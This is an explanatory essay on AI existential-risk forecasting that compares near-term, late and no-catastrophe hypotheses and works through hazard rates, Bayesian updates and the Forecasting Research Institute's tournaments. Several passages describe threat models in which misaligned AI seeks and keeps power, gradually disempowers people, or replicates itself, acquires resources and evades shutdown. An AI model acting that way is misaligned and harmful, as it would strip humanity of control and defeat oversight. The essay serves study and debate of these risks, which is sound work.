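# Is AI catastrophe near or far off? How to compare the timing hypotheses fairly

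## What does it mean to say that an AI catastrophe is near or far off?

A growing body of research treats advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible danger to all of humanity. Some researchers expect a disaster on that scale within a few years, some expect it decades or centuries from now, and others do not expect it at all. Many of them sum up their view as a single percentage, nicknamed "p(doom)" for "probability of doom". That percentage combines at least three things: when AI able to cause a catastrophe will first exist, how likely such AI is to cause one, and how long the process would take.

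An existential catastrophe ("doom") is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Permanent loss of control always counts as an existential catastrophe under the first definition, but not necessarily under Carlsmith's, since he assigns separate probabilities to AI systems permanently disempowering humanity and to that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. Smaller disasters have a separate threshold, such as Carlsmith's example of AI systems causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.

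Transformative AI is AI capable enough to take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or to change the world on a comparable scale. An AI is misaligned if it pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. The arrival date is when transformative AI first exists. A catastrophe might happen months or decades after that date, or never.

Predicted arrival dates for advanced AI vary a good deal with the milestone people choose. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, which an AI could pass while still being unable to take over anything.

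### Event, date and condition

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. P(doom) is meant as a probability, and readers can compare two such probabilities only if they know the event, date and condition attached to each.

A forecast of catastrophe needs to specify the event, because humanity could lose control years before it dies out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who puts most of his probability for a gradual handover of control between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying in the following decade. If asked for the chance of doom by 2040 on this path, he could honestly give a high figure or one near zero, depending on whether "doom" meant loss of control or extinction.

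Leaving out a forecast's condition is at least as misleading. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. These estimates can be compatible because the 75% applies only to a period of about eighteen months in which AI development runs at full speed with no regulation, which may never happen. Someone who gave that period a 20% chance of happening by 2070 would get 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% from this route, which is consistent with Carlsmith's "more than 10%".

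### An early catastrophe

The near-term hypothesis is that transformative AI will arrive within about ten years and a catastrophe will follow soon after. Much of AI research is software engineering, so an AI that could do all of that engineering would speed up work on its own successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that such a system may come soon and would set off "recursive self-improvement", a loop in which each generation of AI builds a better one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that, within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will begin to grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. Further argument is needed to get from this growth in research staff to a catastrophe.

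Gan's model gives an idea of how fast the loop could run from the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. The project estimates that this takes a year and a half at full speed. In Gan's scenario, better models make research ten times as fast over that time for the same computing power. Computing power also grows eightfold, and because research speed rises with the square root of computing power, this multiplies the speed by about another 2.8. By the end, capability advances about 28 times as fast as at the start, and half of the total gain comes in roughly the last three months.

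Safety research has to keep up with that. At full speed, the laboratory in the scenario spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. It would have to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57 to bring it down to about 1% a month. With every chip on safety research, this would take at least 17 months, nearly the length of the whole takeoff (the period from the Automated Coder to the final model). These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, as Gan points out. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the model's precision does not make the near-term story any more probable.

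Carlsmith's argument for why the resulting systems would take control concerns AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it carry them out, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. If such a system had the wrong objectives, it would have a reason to gain and keep power over people, because almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup. Developers might deploy such systems anyway because they are useful and look safe enough, and because competitors are deploying them too.

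Carlsmith says that his main arguments do not depend on any particular date. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Someone who accepts every step of the argument and expects the relevant AI in 2080 holds a long-term hypothesis.

### A late catastrophe: slow arrival and slow spread

The long-term hypothesis is that a catastrophe comes later, either because transformative AI arrives late or because it arrives early but the harm builds slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-developed case for slowness. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limits: inventing new AI methods, building products with them, people and firms deciding to use those products, and that use spreading more widely as workplaces and laws adjust. Electricity did not raise measured factory productivity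 until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of testing on real roads, where errors can kill people, while the game-playing program AlphaZero could practise against itself for a few hours. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

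In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They judged at the time that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but their argument does not depend on that judgement. They claim that powerful AI is limited mostly by organisations, regulation and the pace of real-world experiment, and that a better technical design does not remove these limits.

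Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict a late catastrophe. The late-arrival hypothesis combines the factors they think will slow AI with a belief they do not share, that the AI eventually developed will be dangerous.

The two camps disagree about whether a catastrophe has to wait for AI to spread through the economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. A simpler reply is that, on the near-term story, the decisive research happens inside the developer's own data centres, so it hardly matters how long hospitals and law firms take to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar concession about deliberate misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they accept that an attacker does not have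 to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They rely on stronger defences against attackers instead. Slow spread therefore delays catastrophes that need AI throughout the economy, but does much less to delay others.

### A late catastrophe: slow loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor an AI plotting for power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and wages have accounted for around 60% of output for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep those citizens productive and reasonably cooperative.

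AI that does most work better and more cheaply removes the second support and weakens the first. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that don't. People lose their wages, and with them the spending through which they direct production. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care about representation. Sharing out the new wealth would move the problem from the economy into politics, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer depend on them. All of this can happen without a battle, even if each AI system does just what its owner asked.

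The end state could be either relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure food, land or energy against AI-run competitors. Either is an existential catastrophe on the definition above if it is permanent, though someone who uses "doom" to mean extinction would count at most the second. Relative disempowerment is also hard to date, because ordinary economic statistics could look good throughout. The sensible convention is to date a gradual catastrophe to the point when people can no longer reverse it, even if nobody notices at the time.

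Kasirzadeh draws a slightly different distinction. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events end humanity or permanently ruin its potential. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a world in 2040 where manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses make one another worse. This path is slow until the trigger and then fast, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger.

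A catastrophe that unfolds slowly is also not necessarily far off. Critch's dates for a gradual handover begin in 2030, and Kasirzadeh says that the time axis in the comparison of the two paths is purely illustrative. The gradual path is a long-term hypothesis because of the gap between arrival and catastrophe, and these accounts do not specify how long that gap is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. A long interruption would give institutions time to respond, and a slower path leaves more chances for one.

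### No catastrophe at all

The no-catastrophe hypothesis is that AI never causes an existential catastrophe. It includes futures in which transformative AI never arrives, arrives and stays under human control, or slips out of control for a while before people regain control.

Narayanan and Kapoor give its strongest recent defence, although they stop short of asserting it. They argue that organisations do not trust a system with serious decisions until it has proved reliable at less serious ones, and that a system that followed instructions far too literally would fail long before anyone gave it a factory. They consider deceptive systems a harder problem, but note that the people checking them can inspect their internals, use other AI to help, and add defences around whatever the systems can access. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be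 zero and that research could find that out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurement settled whether it was on course. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement today could reveal whether one will break out. The AI Futures Project rejects giving the risk low priority on the ground that it is speculative, and also rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough.

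Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting probabilities on AI risk. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate from the deck, but AI catastrophe has no useful class of past cases and no precise model, and the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason not to treat anyone's p(doom) as a measurement. Carlsmith calls his own estimate highly unstable, but he argues that people who try to influence the future are betting on it whether or not they write down the odds. Written odds at least let readers check whether a person's beliefs about 2030 are consistent with their beliefs about 2100.

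### From a probability to a rate

A cumulative probability is the chance that an event has happened by a stated date. It can only rise as the date moves out, so a forecaster who gives 10% for 2035 and 20% for 2100 is not contradicting anything. To compare claims over periods of different length one needs a rate. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Add up the hazard over the whole period, call the sum H, and the cumulative probability is

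P = 1 − exp(−H).

Gan's worked example is a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The sum is 0.12, and the probability comes to about 11%. It falls a little short of 12% because the later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely. To go the other way, take H = −ln(1 − P) and divide by the number of years. Three invented claims then look like this:

| Claim | H | Constant yearly hazard | Chance within 10 years at that rate | Chance within 75 years at that rate |
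|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% over 4 years | 0.693 | 0.173 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 10% over 10 years | 0.105 | 0.011 | 10% | 55% |
| 20% over 75 years | 0.223 | 0.003 | 3% | 20% |

The first claim implies a yearly hazard about 58 times that of the last, although "fifty per cent" and "twenty per cent" sound much closer than that.

The last two columns, though, show the problem with taking the constant rate literally. It turns a 10% chance over ten years into 55% over seventy-five, but someone who gives the first figure may not accept the second. They may think the next decade is the dangerous one, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through it. A constant rate also hides when the danger occurs within the period. A 20% chance over 75 years could reflect a near-term view, with a hazard of 0.045 a year for five years and none afterwards, or a long-term view, with no hazard for fifty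 years and then about 0.009 a year.

Worse, a constant hazard rules out the no-catastrophe hypothesis. Any positive rate, kept up for long enough, makes the event practically certain. Even a rate of 0.003 a year gives a probability of about 95% over a thousand years. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI never causes an existential catastrophe must believe that the hazard eventually falls away, because its sum over the whole future can be no more than 0.36.

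Calendar time may not be the right way to measure how near a catastrophe is. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model. State hazard builds up every month, while step hazard depends on how much capability increases, however long the increase takes. If developers slow down, they spread the same steps over more months. This lowers the yearly step hazard but not its total, and the extra months add state hazard. A yearly hazard rate therefore depends partly on developers' decisions.

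### Arrival times danger

For any period, the chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives in that period is the chance of the arrival multiplied by the chance that AI arriving then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to an arrival within ten years and 30% to a catastrophe if that happens. The product is 6%. Suppose the same forecaster gives 60% to a later arrival and 10% to a catastrophe in that case. The product is again 6%. The total is 12%, with the remaining 20% of the probability on transformative AI never arriving. Half of this person's doom comes from early AI and half from late AI, although a late arrival is three times as likely. (The 30% and the 10% are only for illustration; whether an early arrival really is more dangerous is a separate dispute.)

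A second forecaster might also reach 6% for early AI, but from a 10% chance of early arrival and a 60% chance of catastrophe if it comes. The two forecasters agree on the product, but if AI did arrive early, one would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other at 60%. Even before then, they ought to react differently to the same news, because progress in automating research bears mainly on the chance of early arrival, while evidence about whether AI systems obey their developers bears mainly on the chance of catastrophe if it comes.

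The split sorts catastrophes by when the AI arrives, but the catastrophe itself may happen later. If AI arrives in 2030 and humanity loses its last real influence in 2075, the case counts as early arrival and also fits the long-term hypothesis. A complete forecast would also include a probability distribution for the delay between arrival and catastrophe, which hardly anyone provides.

### Weighing new evidence

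A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before counting a given body of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another. Bayes' rule states that the posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the prior is 20% on the near-term hypothesis, 40% on the long-term one and 40% on no catastrophe. Then, within some stated year, AI takes over most of the research work at a leading laboratory. Suppose this had an 80% chance of happening if the near-term hypothesis is true, and a 40% chance under each of the other two. The likelihood ratio of near-term to long-term is 2, so the odds between them rise from 1:2 to 1:1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.16 in all three cases, so each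 hypothesis has a posterior probability of one third. The odds between a long-term catastrophe and none stay the same, because the observation was equally probable under both.

The 40% for no catastrophe is the weakest assumption. That hypothesis includes futures in which powerful AI comes early and turns out well, and those futures make automated research just as likely as the near-term hypothesis does. If someone's entire no-catastrophe share consists of such futures, the likelihood under that hypothesis should also be 80%. The same news then raises the near-term hypothesis from 20% to 25% and no catastrophe from 40% to 50%.

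## How likely do forecasters think a catastrophe is by 2030, by 2100 and later?

Published forecasts of an AI catastrophe range from one in a million to 50%, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they answered different questions. We start with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) because its participants all answered the same questions.

### The 2022 tournament

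*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes a project that collected forecasts about humanity's future from 169 participants. Roughly half were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on questions about the next year or two. Participants worked in teams for four months, wrote out their reasons, and then reviewed other teams' forecasts. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so FRI tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and correctly predicted what the others would say.

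The tournament's two main questions on AI risk were about catastrophe and extinction. FRI defined a catastrophe as AI causing the death of 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Extinction meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction by the end of 2030. By 2100, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe and 0.38% of extinction, while the median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

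The superforecasters' figures imply an average yearly hazard rate for catastrophe about 25 times as high between 2031 and 2100 as in the eight years after the tournament. They expected the overall risk to be small and most of it to come after 2030.

Even within this one tournament, whether AI or nuclear weapons seemed the greater risk depended on the threshold. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

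FRI also asked what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as thoroughly, arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying the two figures suggests that at least half of their extinction risk came from AGI arriving by 2070, and the rest from AGI arriving later and from weaker AI. This is rough arithmetic on group medians, and may not match any individual superforecaster's views. But it suggests that their overall estimate was low in good part because they doubted AGI would arrive by 2070.

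Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, the superforecasters' answers on extinction by 2030 ranged from exactly zero, which is hard to defend for an event that is merely unlikely, to 21.9%. People also may not express very small probabilities reliably. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee who discussed this under the institute's announcement was surprised by the size of the effect. He expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly thought about the subject before and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities, but he had no measurement of how much smaller. It seems safest to read 0.0001% as "negligible" and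 not to give much weight to the number of zeros.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A good forecasting record also does not always go with a low estimate. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. This figure is not directly comparable with the XPT's 2.13% because it refers to a takeover, but the gap is too large for the difference in wording to explain all of it.

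Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, despite the bonuses. FRI therefore brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023, half of them sceptical of AI risk and half concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, which are useful because the same people forecast several outcomes and dates.

### The forecasts side by side

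Other forecasts cover different events and nearer dates. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 and published the answers in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In a business-as-usual scenario, the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030. When the experts assumed pragmatic countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

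In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at about 10% or more. Another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, thinks the odds of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 are about even if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Event | Date | Condition | Who and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
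| AI kills 10% of humanity within five years | end of 2030 | none | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% |
| The same | 2100 | none | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| The same | 2100 | none | XPT AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Extinction through AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | end of 2030 | none | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% |
| The same | 2100 | none | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
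| The same | 2100 | none | XPT AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | none | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, 2023 | 1% and 32% |
| Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years, through AI | 2100 | none | the same participants, 2023 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | none | Carlsmith, 2021, revised 2022 | about 5%, then over 10% |
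| For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | business as usual | 272 experts, late 2025 | over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| AI catastrophe | within ten years | none | Hinton and Hubinger, September 2026 | about 10% or more |
| AI catastrophe | end of 2030 | no deliberate slowdown | Jurkovic, 2026 | about 50% |

The Delphi study's probability in the last column is about a thousand times higher than the superforecasters' for roughly the same years, mostly because the study counts much smaller events as catastrophes. The XPT's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi threshold is a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, even if nobody dies. That sum is less than a thousandth of annual world output and a tenth of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold for a smaller disaster. An expert could expect several "catastrophes"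 of this kind by 2030 and still agree with the superforecasters about extinction.

The 18 risks also can't be added together, because the categories overlap heavily. A single cyberattack with a new model could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one event would satisfy several forecasts. If the risks were independent, 18 risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

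Jurkovic's even odds apply only if AI development continues at full speed. Suppose a reader accepts them, gives a deliberate slowdown a 50% chance, and thinks a slowdown would cut the risk by the end of 2030 to 5%. The reader's overall figure is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 28%. A reader who also accepts Jurkovic's odds but thinks a slowdown very unlikely ends up close to 50%.

Some press summaries of Hinton's and Hubinger's forecasts changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to a little over four. A 10% chance over ten years is a hazard of about 1% a year, and at that rate the chance by the end of 2030 is only about 4%. A 10% chance over four years would mean a yearly hazard of 2.6%. The summaries therefore made the two men's estimates of the risk over the next few years appear two and a half times as high as they were.

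Carlsmith's figure covers only catastrophes caused by AI that seeks power. It leaves out people using AI to kill, but it can include a permanent disempowerment that billions of people survive. Rosenberg and colleagues' definition includes extinction by any route, as well as a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. It excludes a future in which people live comfortably under AI systems that they can never again control. This exclusion matters for understanding what the two groups in their study disagree about.

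### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The 2023 project was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to describe each other's position fairly and agree beforehand what evidence would bring them closer. FRI chose 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and had argued well for that estimate. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected each to put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Because FRI picked the two groups for their disagreement, their medians don't show how opinion divides among experts in general.

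The work lasted eight weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle some of their disagreements. Sceptics also read the main arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists from the AI laboratory DeepMind and elsewhere.

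At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate explains little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to the newly released GPT-4. The two groups' final ranges nearly met, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

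The two groups seem to have disagreed despite understanding each other's arguments. In a survey afterwards, members of each group could state the other side's best arguments much as that side did. The sceptics held that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned participants replied that survival also needs many things to go right, and that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics also started from the precedent of a world that usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

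Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project disagreed about what the stalemate means. One suggested that the concerned side has to rely on long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing of the kind has ever happened. Another agreed but thought the burden of proof still falls on whoever predicts the break, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong and this one had failed to persuade people selected for good judgement. The second reader has a point about the strength of the argument, but the superforecasters' record covers questions about the next year or two. Nobody has shown that the same habits work over 77 years, and many participants on both sides acknowledged this about their own forecasts.

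### Cruxes and the value of information

The project mainly aimed to find "cruxes", which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. The participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it happened. FRI used these estimates to calculate how likely each participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

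A good crux for one person needs a reasonable chance of going either way, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these in a measure called value of information. Let p be a person's present probability of catastrophe, c the probability that the crux event happens, p₁ the probability of catastrophe if it does, and p₀ the probability if it does not. Uncertainty about a probability x is S(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and greatest at one half. The value of information is the expected fall in uncertainty:

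VOI = S(p) − [c × S(p₁) + (1 − c) × S(p₀)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. Learning the answer would lower her uncertainty from 0.217 to an average of 0.213. That reduction, 0.0045 before rounding, is about 2% of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

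Because the score uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15% to 18%. But a sceptic at 0.1% is already nearly certain and has little uncertainty left to remove, so an oracle would be worth about 70 times as much to someone at 25%. It is therefore fairer to compare questions by the percentage of the maximum score they achieve. On this scale, 2% was a good score. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question, the median was 5.3% among the concerned participants and 9.5% among the sceptics.

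The two groups' top-ranked questions had little in common. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. The concerned would learn most from whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's would not change. Each side would change its mind if the people it already trusts did so first. That is reasonable assuming those people would change their minds only for good reasons, but it doesn't help an outsider judge which reasons would be good.

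The median member of either group would not change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year up to 2030, or if a law required tests before a model's release, though both are familiar topics in arguments about AI. Participants disagreed more about the effect of much faster growth. FRI asked about world growth above 15% in some year before 2070, to which the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about a catastrophe, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as proof that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as proof that people had managed to control it.

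### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring opponents together. They paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and estimated how far the two people in each pair would disagree once they knew the answer to a question. One question did much better than the rest and, in its long or short version, was the best question for 49 of the pairs. It asks whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, will find by the end of 2030 that models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

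The pair in the middle of the ranking consists of Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9% (the names are aliases). They disagree by 22.7 percentage points. If METR finds the abilities, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap *grows* to about 30 points. If it does not, Blake stays near 0.2%, Yael drops to 19.4%, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Blake thinks a positive finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these by a kind of average into 22%, and expect the gap to fall by about 5%, or 1.2 points. (Weighting the two gaps directly gives a fall of 1 point. Their own calculation uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

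The expected gap shrinks so little because a consistent forecaster cannot expect to change their mind in a known direction. Their present forecast already averages over the possible answers. If Blake and Yael gave the METR finding the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not change. It shrinks only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. Yael's probability for the finding is about 9 points above the compromise figure, and her forecast for 2100 differs by 11 points depending on the answer, so the expected gap shrinks by 9% of 11 points, or about 1 point. For one question to narrow the gap much more, two people would have to disagree strongly about an event in the next few years and also agree that it decides what happens by 2100.

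The limit is tighter for sceptics because their forecasts start low. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, since otherwise their present forecast would be higher. As the Forecasting Research Institute writes in its summary, if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less to begin with.

The 5% figure is an average over possible answers, seen from 2023, for one pair and one question, so the evidence of the 2020s could turn out to be worth more. The median sceptic would raise their probability tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, after a positive METR finding, but in 2023 gave that finding only a 1% chance. FRI also did not ask what people would believe after several surprising events, which could move a sceptic much further than any one would. Such events tend to occur together, though, so a reader can't simply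 multiply the separate updates.

### What the METR question asks

For a positive answer to this crux, METR "or a project with similar objectives" has to *conclude* by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models can devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, effectively acquire resources, and successfully evade deactivation when operating "in the wild". All three are required. This is narrower than asking whether AI "becomes dangerous", which is how people often describe the crux. The question can be settled before the deadline only if the answer is positive.

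An alarming incident is therefore not enough by itself. An AI that breaks out of a test environment might show part of the third ability, but the escape wouldn't show whether it could pay for its own computing power or copy itself to new machines, and an evaluator would still have to draw the conclusion. An incident isn't strictly necessary either. The question is about what models can do, so evaluators could in principle reach their verdict from tests, even if no model had escaped.

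One sceptic, James, objected that even a "yes" might mean little, because the AI could have the abilities only barely, the question doesn't require it to harm anyone, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their defences. Several concerned participants partly agreed. They thought a positive finding would mean that powerful AI was coming sooner, but also that the tests were good enough to catch the danger in time. Although this question was the strongest crux in the study, the median concerned participant, asked to spend an hour on it, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 25% after a positive finding and only slightly lower, at about 23%, after a negative one.

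Participants also spent ten minutes on a short version of the same question, which gives an idea of how firm these numbers are. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 40% chance in the short version and 25% in the hour-long version, which was worded very slightly differently. The median sceptic gave it 1% in both.

### Is the dispute about timing?

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI or by people using it, a 50% fall in the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The two groups gave similar answers, with the median concerned participant putting the chance that at least one of these happens by 3023 at 40% and the median sceptic putting it at 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the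 careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has as its main point that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

The groups spread the risk over the centuries very differently. The hazard rates below are calculated from the medians using the method already described, counting from 2023.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Yearly hazard, concerned | Yearly hazard, sceptics |
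|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% | | |

The concerned group thinks most of the risk falls in this century. If humanity gets through it, they think the danger almost disappears, so the sceptics are more worried about the period from 2100 onwards. The sceptics' column adds up to about 110% because the medians in different rows can belong to different people. Adding their three periods gives nearly 40%, the same as the concerned group's total, while subtracting the last row from 100% gives 30%. The two groups' totals are similar either way, but the exact difference between 30% and 40% is not reliable.

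Some sceptics did say they were mostly disputing the date. James said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to build such an AI, time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone. The groups' forecasts of when AI will displace humans as the main influence on the future also suggest a disagreement about timing. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

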